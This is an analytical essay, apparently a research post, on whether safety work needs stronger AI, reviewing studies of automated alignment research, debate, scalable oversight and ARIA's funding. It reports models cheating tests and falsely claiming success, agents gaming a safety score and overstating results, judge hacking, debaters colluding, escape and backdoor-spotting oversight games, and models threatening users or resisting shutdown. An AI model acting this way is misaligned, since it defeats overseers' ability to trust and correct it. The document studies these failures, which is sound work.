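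Recent releases show dangerous abilities arriving while some research skills are still missing, an order nobody designing the loop in 2022 would have chosen. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Yet it did very badly on a test, described below, of judging safety research. OpenAI uses the model internally under extra monitoring, so it evidently does not think *t*<sub>D</sub> has passed.

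AI has also begun to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimates that AI makes this research about 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic, and possibly up to 3 times as fast. The estimate is for AI research and development, so we can't infer from it how much faster the company's alignment research has become. If alignment research has sped up much less, Carlsmith's worry that AI will automate capability work first is already coming true.

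### Catching an AI's mistakes

OpenAI's plan assumed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance. Bowkis and colleagues think this is wrong for some of the most important work. They worry that even if the AI doesn't sabotage the research, it could produce a safety assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong.

Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, like proving a theorem, and fuzzy tasks, which don't, so experts may reasonably disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement is systematically wrong about them. One example is deciding what a test result implies about a future AI's alignment. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance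 to do great harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, and judge how informative those are.

People make mistakes at such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch. One is that if developers train a model by rewarding work that human judges approve of, the training removes the errors judges notice and leaves the ones reviewers are most likely to miss.

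AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For instance, an AI might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell that it is in a test. This flaw is easy to fix once someone notices it. Later, AI systems may make arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use concepts that humans do not have.

The fourth reason is that errors in AI research are more likely to be correlated, since copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the next agent is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If every error would come from the same mistaken assumption, shared by all ten papers, the chance is 10%. The combined assessment can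 therefore be wildly overconfident even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct. The volume of AI research makes this worse, because reviewers have less time for each paper and more possible connections between papers to trace.

In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light waves travel through an invisible ether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, a developer might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, so Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems have to do these tasks reliably the first time.

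Researchers have proposed two ways to get reliable alignment research from AI when the work is hard to check, but neither yet works well enough. Developers could use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into easier ones. They could also train AI on similar tasks that people can score, and hope that the skill carries over to the hard task. But to find out whether it does, someone has to be able to score the hard task.

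The paper cites failures by existing models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that AI work contains plenty of errors, but they are weak evidence for the paper's main claim, a prediction that the worst errors will go unnoticed, because researchers had to catch these errors to count them.

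Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can start with the parts of alignment research that are easier to check. He distinguishes three kinds of research: research that tries to improve a number, normal science, and conceptual research, where there is no better test than thinking hard. Much alignment research is normal science in his sense, with experiments that other people can repeat and hypotheses that make predictions, and people have a good record of evaluating such work. He also includes mathematics in normal science, so the progress on formal proofs supports his view.

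His plan is to automate this part and then use a huge amount of it to make the rest easier. For example, AI researchers could test oversight methods or study how a model's behaviour on tasks that people can check predicts its behaviour on other tasks. He adds that trouble with evaluation also slows the automation of capability research and other sciences, so companies have a commercial reason to solve it. He admits that their solutions might come too late, and that a scheming AI would require much stricter checks because it could hold back good research as well as submit bad research.

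Both positions accept that conceptual judgements are hard to check. They disagree mostly about how much ordinary experiments depend on such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated red teaming, in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from another model, involves choosing which behaviours to look for and how to interpret each result. Carlsmith's starting point is sound if a competent reviewer can see when an AI makes these choices badly. Otherwise, the errors will end up in the tools that researchers meant to use for checking everything else.

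### Raising a safety score

The best result so far for automated alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper covers ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results.

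Each method received a score on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents could not score well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, and kept one benchmark secret.

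On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all of the open-ended conversations that a separate auditing tool used to look for bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave and did not just raise their benchmark scores. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise.

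Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150.

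The comparison favours the agents in several ways, as the paper acknowledges. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The main target models were tiny by current standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), although the agents also improved two models of 32 and 72 billion. The result still matters, but it concerns a division of labour in which people decide what to measure and AI searches for ways to improve the score.

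Even with a clear score, some agents cheated. Monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, such as resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance, or secretly using benchmark data. The researchers excluded these runs. The true rate could be higher, because the monitors may have missed some cheating.

OpenAI has seen similar progress on everyday research tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Most of these tasks are the kind that Leike expected the field to automate anyway.

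The agents do less well when they have to invent the method and there is no easy way to raise the score. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still fell short of it. The test covered only one problem, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

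### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the original authors to review the agent's papers. The agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus money for computing. It completed all the engineering without help. The original authors gave its papers overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

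The agents proposed directions much like the human authors' but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never really changed direction. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on one of the questions, using OpenAI's own agent software, and had nearly all the same problems.

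Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them more critical. Still, they were confident in their judgments, and the faults they described were not subtle.

The result supports Bowkis and colleagues on one point, since the errors were mainly ones of judgement about ordinary experiments. But the reviewers easily saw the faults, as Carlsmith would expect of normal science. AI reviewers noticed many of them too. The agents asked for AI reviews over dozens of rounds, and none recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the paper when they should have changed the research. People can catch these errors for now, but we can infer little from this about a model whose papers are good enough to persuade experts.

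Newer models have not clearly overcome the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's research, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for plans to have AI help review AI research.

### Judging which research is worth doing

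Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test judgement more directly in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

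The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models scored close to the 50% expected by chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agentic work. In a rerun that Sarah Wang describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

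With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5's 60% is about 55 correct answers, while guessing would average 46. The pairs also draw on only 50 proposals, so they are not fully independent. The test therefore cannot reliably rank the models. But if judgement had improved as fast as coding, we would expect the newest models to score well above chance, and they do not.

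Some of the failures look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 also scored 60% at its highest level of reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest, so some of the ability may already be available to people who pay for more computing.

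A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong fairly objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the reader thought Fable 5 had reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. A more serious problem is that TASTE rewards agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

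Comparing proposals with later research avoids some of this difficulty. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The models covered much the same topics as the human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most for their chance of success and least for presentation. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models do not seem to have found good directions that people had missed. The sample is far larger than in TASTE, but it covers research in general rather than alignment specifically.

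The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which separated judgement from coding by having one AI, or a human expert, choose the experiments while another AI carried them out. *TasteVal* measured judgement by the computing time needed to reach a given result. If the best human expert needs 40 hours on a chip and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it chose experiments better than the experts did. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months.

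TasteVal has only eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of them. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, and someone else had already decided that each problem was worth solving. Their result shows that models have become very good at deciding what to try next when they soon find out whether it worked, so AI isn't simply good at engineering and bad at judgement. The tests without quick feedback show no comparable improvement, and much of alignment research lacks such feedback.

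This matters for premises 1 and 3. Opus 4.8 already reduced measured failures in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who wants a stronger model for that purpose has to explain why Opus 4.8 is not enough. If the missing capability is the judgement to choose between research directions, the developer should show that its recent models have been improving at this. TASTE gives little reason to expect that improvement from the next general model.

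Part of the shortage is also on the human side. Before any discussion, the researchers in TASTE agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in cases where a researcher was strongly confident after talking the disagreement through. OpenAI's plan has people reviewing the AI's research, and developers need reliable human judgements to train and test an AI reviewer. Collecting more of these judgements takes a lot of experienced researchers' time, but it can start without a stronger model.

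## Scalable oversight: does a stronger supervisor help if the supervised AI is stronger too?

Reviewing alignment research is difficult partly because experts disagree about what good research looks like. Scalable oversight deals with the more general problem of AI work that is too hard for its supervisors to judge, even when a clear right answer exists. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to get higher ratings. OpenAI pointed out in its 2022 plan that this assumes people can evaluate the answers accurately, which is hard when the answer is, say, a large program.

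### Three ways to help a supervisor

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate between two AI systems. Each answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow these arguments even without having thought of them.

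Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the judge can be much weaker than the debaters. Suppose one debater, Alice, says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can't count them. The other debater, Bob, thinks her number is wrong and asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these must be wrong, so he asks her to split that half again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Bob has to know which half is wrong each time, so the debaters need to be good at the task even though the judge doesn't. Real arguments may not divide this neatly, and a debater can make a persuasive case that is too complicated for the judge to evaluate.

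In AI-assisted critique, a simpler method, one model lists the problems in another model's answer, and a person decides whether they are real. The method grew out of recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People rate an AI agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions become the reward for training the agent. Agents trained this way then help people evaluate the next agent, which makes the process recursive. In an early OpenAI test, people found 50% more flaws in summaries on average when they had AI critiques.

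Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor as it is. A weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a strong model learns from the labels. Researchers hope the strong model already understands the task well enough to learn what the labels are meant to teach without copying all the mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measured how much of the gap this training closes between the supervisor's score and the score the strong model gets after training on correct labels. This measure is much like the score in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If the two scores are 60% and 90%, a strong model that scores 75% after weak supervision has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it, and nearly 80% when the researchers also encouraged it to make confident predictions. It did much worse at learning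 which chatbot answers people prefer, and the paper presents its methods as a proof of concept.

### Helpers and subjects of experiment

All three methods need capable models, which debate researchers now have. In 2018 no AI could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The debaters could reveal six pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as judge, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) still described machine learning as "too primitive" for many interesting debates. This was a case of premise 1, but the paper proposed that people play the debaters, rather than waiting for better models, so that researchers could start learning how well human judges cope. Recent experiments use commercial models as debaters, so the K that was missing in 2018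 is now available.

In early work on AI critique, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that people rated larger models' critiques as more helpful, although human critiques were still better.

Researchers also need capable models to experiment on, because testing a method for supervising a stronger AI requires an AI that outperforms its supervisor. They can create that gap in ability by choosing a weak supervisor, as when they had a GPT-2-level model supervise GPT-4, and much of the work needs only such a gap. But they cannot reproduce failures that appear only in models stronger than any that exist, such as arguments that no human can follow.

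### What happens when both sides improve

The developer in the opening example wants a new model because it would find flaws that the current one misses. Suppose it finds twice as many flaws in the current model's code. But the new model will probably write much of the code too, and the flaws in its code may be harder to find. The general objection is that oversight depends on the capability gap between the supervisor and the AI it supervises, so work that makes both more capable may not improve oversight.

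Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made this measurable in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using the Elo scores that chess players use. (Tegmark is one of the co-authors.) If the supervisor is *d* points behind the AI it supervises, its chance of winning a contest between them is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

A supervisor 400 points behind wins 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, of the time, and one 200 points behind wins 24%. Only the difference counts, so if both sides gain 300 points, the supervisor's chances stay the same.

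These scores measure skill at a particular oversight task, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play four games as both supervisor and supervised AI, and compared their scores with a public ranking of general ability. They then fitted a line for each role to estimate the supervisor's chance of success when the supervised AI is 400 points ahead in general ability.

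| Game | Supervisor's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Supervisor | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out the one player with a secret hostile role | Supervisor | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Supervised AI | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Supervisor | 9.4% |

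Debate looks much better than the other methods, but at this gap its estimated success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

The third column matters to the objection because equal gains in general ability can help or hurt the supervisor, depending on the task. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds 1 point to the supervisor's score in the game and half a point to the supervised AI's. If the supervisor starts 200 points behind in the game and both models gain 200 points of general ability, the gap shrinks to 100 points and the supervisor's chance of winning rises from 24% to 36%. If the rates are reversed, the gap grows to 300 points and the chance falls to 15%. In Backdoor Code, equal gains hurt the supervisor. Stronger models produced working flaws more often, though they were no better at hiding the ones that worked.

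The percentages deserve little weight. The models' general scores spanned only 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The models were also instructed to play a role, and a truly misaligned AI may behave differently. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets. The large variation in the balance between tasks is more useful, because it means a developer can't assume that the supervisor will gain an advantage as frontier models improve.

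The success rates can also be applied to oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next supervisor. Every step has to succeed. If the task favours neither side, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 lowers the chance of success from 9% to about 6% (0.24 × 0.24). But if the task favours the supervisor by 400 points when the two models are equally able, and game skill rises one for one with general ability, a single step of 400 points succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps of 200 succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% overall. So where oversight works well, it tends to work better with smaller jumps between generations, provided that someone does the checking each time.

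Oversight also includes auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents, as UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes. Two papers from late 2026 found that some advances in capability make models harder to oversee: UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al.).

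### Whether a weaker judge can be enough

Supporters of scalable oversight reply that judging work is often easier than doing it. A novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score at the end of the game. Leike and colleagues made this one of their two main assumptions, and noted exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as producing it. They thought the assumption would hold for these questions too if the AI also had to explain its answer.

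If this is right, the supervisor needs to be good enough for the task but may not need to keep up with the AI it supervises. Haosen Wang (2026) tested the two possibilities in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training small models to solve school mathematics problems with a judge's approval as the reward. With one mid-sized judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

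Across 12 pairings of a judge with a model, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less badly in the end (a correlation of −0.69). The judge's lead over the model was a weaker predictor (−0.30, which could easily be chance). In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of its lead. The judge was at least as large as the model in all but one pairing, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervisors that are clearly weaker than the models they supervise.

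The best evidence on weaker supervisors comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, again using an AI judge's approval as the reward. The judge was a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the problems, and the trained model soon overtook it. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in the other a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The critic earned more reward the less the judge approved of the solution.

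Without the critic, the judge became less and less reliable, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the small gain at the peak, because on tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

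The critic and the solver were the same model in two roles, so they improved together. In preliminary tests with a separate critic that did not learn, debate did no better than having no critic. When the researchers weakened the judge, an extra round of debate made up for most of the loss. In this experiment, the critic had to keep up with the solver, but the judge did not.

This weakens the case for hurry. If a model can act as its own critic, developers don't need to build a stronger helper in advance. This works only if the two roles oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Also, when its critiques had no length limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict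 them. Their limits of up to 150 words fixed the length problem, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They don't yet know whether the benefit carries over to tasks without a checkable answer, where developers need it most.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, and compared debate with a version in which the stronger model simply defended its own answer. Debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings, although in one of these the gain fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. The gain was largest when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

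In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. So a gap in ability can also be useful, if the critic is more capable than the judge and the judge still checks what the critic says. Five pairings are not many, but the finding suggests that a developer could cheaply test for both conditions before relying on debate. Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

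### Human judges

People do not become more capable as AI does, so the gap between them and the AI they supervise will keep growing unless they get help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges picked the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one of the answers, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

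Accuracy started low partly because the study was designed to have about half of the judges begin with a false belief about the topic. Since 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options, the result shows that debate can correct mistaken people, but not that it makes them reliable. Combining several judges' votes worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. The AI judges had less room to improve than the human judges, but the results still suggest that developers can't assume debate will help if they replace people with AI judges.

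How the help is presented also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. It improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A more capable assistant would not remove this problem, and might make it worse if people got used to it being right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it hard to help judges who had already seen an answer from a usually correct AI.

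### Learning from weaker supervisors

The gap seems to matter more in weak-to-strong training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when supervisor and student were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter supervisor helped a 7-billion-parameter student much more than a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor did. This fits the central objection fairly well, since strengthening the student without improving the supervisor would widen the gap.

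Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, report a more serious failure. After simple weak-to-strong training, the strong model often performed worse than its weak supervisors on data unlike its training data. A developer supervising a new kind of AI would often be in this situation. The researchers improved the results by using several weak supervisors and learning which ones to trust. This method beat others by more than 30% on the unfamiliar data, and it didn't require a model more capable than the ones they already had.

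### Better supervisors or a stronger frontier

Several of the most promising improvements don't require advancing the frontier of AI capability. Developers can train a critic alongside the model it criticises, train a model specifically to find flaws, use their best existing model as the judge, show human judges evidence before verdicts, or combine several people's votes. In Engels and colleagues' terms, these methods raise the supervisor's score in the game without raising the general ability of the AI it supervises. I think developers should prioritize them because each can improve oversight without making the supervised AI harder to oversee.

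There is a narrower case for a stronger frontier if even the best existing model isn't capable enough to supervise. Even then, the new model needs an advantage over whatever it will supervise. The developer in the example could get one by using the new model only to review code and leaving the current model to write it. The developer would then give up the new model's coding ability, which is probably what customers would pay for, and someone would still have to check that the reviewer was reporting what it found.

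If the developer wants to use the new model for both jobs, it should show that reviewing improves faster than writing. It could have each of its past models review code from its own generation, then measure the share of flaws found, counting both flaws planted for the test and mistakes in the original code that were discovered later. If that share has risen from one generation to the next, the developer has some reason to expect the new model to continue the trend. If it has fallen, more capable models would make the problem worse. The 2022 critique study is slightly encouraging because larger models wrote more helpful critiques even of their own answers, although Elasky and colleagues note that those answers were also harder to critique. But a helpful critique may still miss the most important flaw.

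The developer should also say which oversight method it will use, and on which model. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Laboratories may do more than they publish, but a company that has not yet used its current models as supervisors has a weak case that it needs stronger ones.

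## Is the capability already here, or coming anyway?

Each of the three methods needs something different from stronger AI, and existing models already supply part of it.

| | Provable safety | Automated alignment research | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs from stronger AI | Proof search, and help with drafting specifications and world models | Good judgement about research that has no quick score | Supervisors that improve faster than the AI they supervise |
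| What stronger AI does not supply | Agreement on what counts as harm, measurements of the world, trusted hardware | Agreement among human experts about what good research looks like | More capable human judges, or an advantage when both sides improve equally |
| How cheaply people can check the output | Almost free for proofs; specifications and world models need careful expert reading | Cheap where a benchmark exists; otherwise slow expert review, which may miss the worst errors | Cheap on tasks with an answer key; elsewhere it depends on what the judge can follow |
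| What existing models already do | Prove that test programs for 123 software libraries cannot crash on inputs up to a set size | Reduce ten measured failures in small models | Work as debaters, critics and judges, with good results on competition mathematics |

Models took over much of the routine research only recently. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's alignment researchers wrote most of their code by hand at the start of 2025, and that a year later Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard experiments, audited other models for misbehaviour and read most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Models may still lack the judgement to choose what to research, but Leike says his team spends very little of its time on such choices.

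Leike is less encouraging about scalable oversight. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear test of success and made little progress. He doesn't really know why, but his best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the tasks for which the team has reliable labels, so its techniques have nothing to improve. If so, the researchers need better test tasks more than a better model.

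### A funder that stopped paying for capability

ARIA had to decide whether to pay for a capability that might arrive without its help. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed, set out to build gatekeepers for systems such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from that April, lists four jobs for which the method needed machine learning: helping experts write world models, drawing consistent conclusions from them, verifying that a plan is safe, and training controllers that come with guarantees. The researchers would train versions of an existing frontier model for these jobs. ARIA set aside £18 million for the work and planned to give all of it to one non-profit.

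This version of the safety-needs argument was careful because the money would have paid for specialised training rather than a generally stronger model. ARIA still warned that success would bring "substantial misuse risks". The full call in June, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards.

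Applicants also had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools did each job. They then had to predict how much their own work and general AI progress would each change the scores over two years. This question tests premise 3 directly, and any funder could ask it.

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He had come to think that ARIA would probably select no team, because he now expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default". When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

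ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. (She has since succeeded Dalrymple as director.) AI agents will produce the proofs, so people can concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. So the money now pays mostly for things a stronger model would not supply. Ammann adds that the tools' value still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and she leaves open whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

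The agency is still interested in the capability. Dalrymple said that ARIA would release the tools openly so that frontier laboratories could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. A proof checker gives good training feedback because a model has to prove that its code is right in every case, which is much harder to fake than passing a few tests. He called this a win-win, since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable. But the laboratories would presumably train general models this way, so ARIA may help bring forward the capability it decided not to fund.

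Fast progress also undermined part of the programme's original purpose. ARIA had wanted to show that AI could be useful behind a gatekeeper, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. Ammann now thinks international agreement is unlikely to come in time. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA dropped its planned call for work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its current funding page, it now pays teams to use existing AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks each result. So K was coming anyway, but by then the world was less likely to use it as ARIA had hoped, which is the worry behind premise 5.

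The case shows that a funder can accept premise 1 and still find a better use for its money, given what is coming anyway. But it is only one case, and in some respects an easy one, because ARIA could rely on companies with far larger budgets to supply the capability. Those companies can't all rely on each other in the same way. Dalrymple's forecast has also held up better for some of the four jobs than others. AI has since become very good at verification, but there is no comparable result for world models, where Dickson's critique gives reasons to expect slower progress.

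### Whether researchers have enough to study

AI safety researchers also need capable AI to experiment on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that companies built AI capable enough for this some time ago. They make the case in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their examples include Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users, and later models that cheated and tried to hide it, or resisted shutdown in experiments. Nobody has worked out exactly why these models behaved this way.

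Yudkowsky and Soares say there is now enough material to occupy researchers for decades. They tell any executive who really was building AI only to study alignment that the plan succeeded and "You can stop pushing." They grant that needing something to study was a somewhat better argument in 2015, though they opposed it then too. They infer that the people who kept pushing were never building AI just for alignment.

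That inference counts against anyone who gave alignment research as their only reason, but few companies did. Anthropic called it a major reason and also cited competition. A company could also sincerely believe that the most important failures have not appeared yet. Still, if a developer says it needs more capable models to study, we should expect its plans to change once it has them. Amodei did change his advice on speed when he decided that researchers could learn plenty from current models. It would be useful to ask other developers, before they train their next model, what they would need to be able to study before agreeing to slow down.

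The main counterargument is that future systems may fail in ways that present ones do not. Leike writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, many current methods will no longer work in the same way. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, adds a reason to want stronger AI as a helper. He says in *An Alien Mind* that the field has no satisfactory theory of how a model will carry what it learned in training into new situations, and is unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI.

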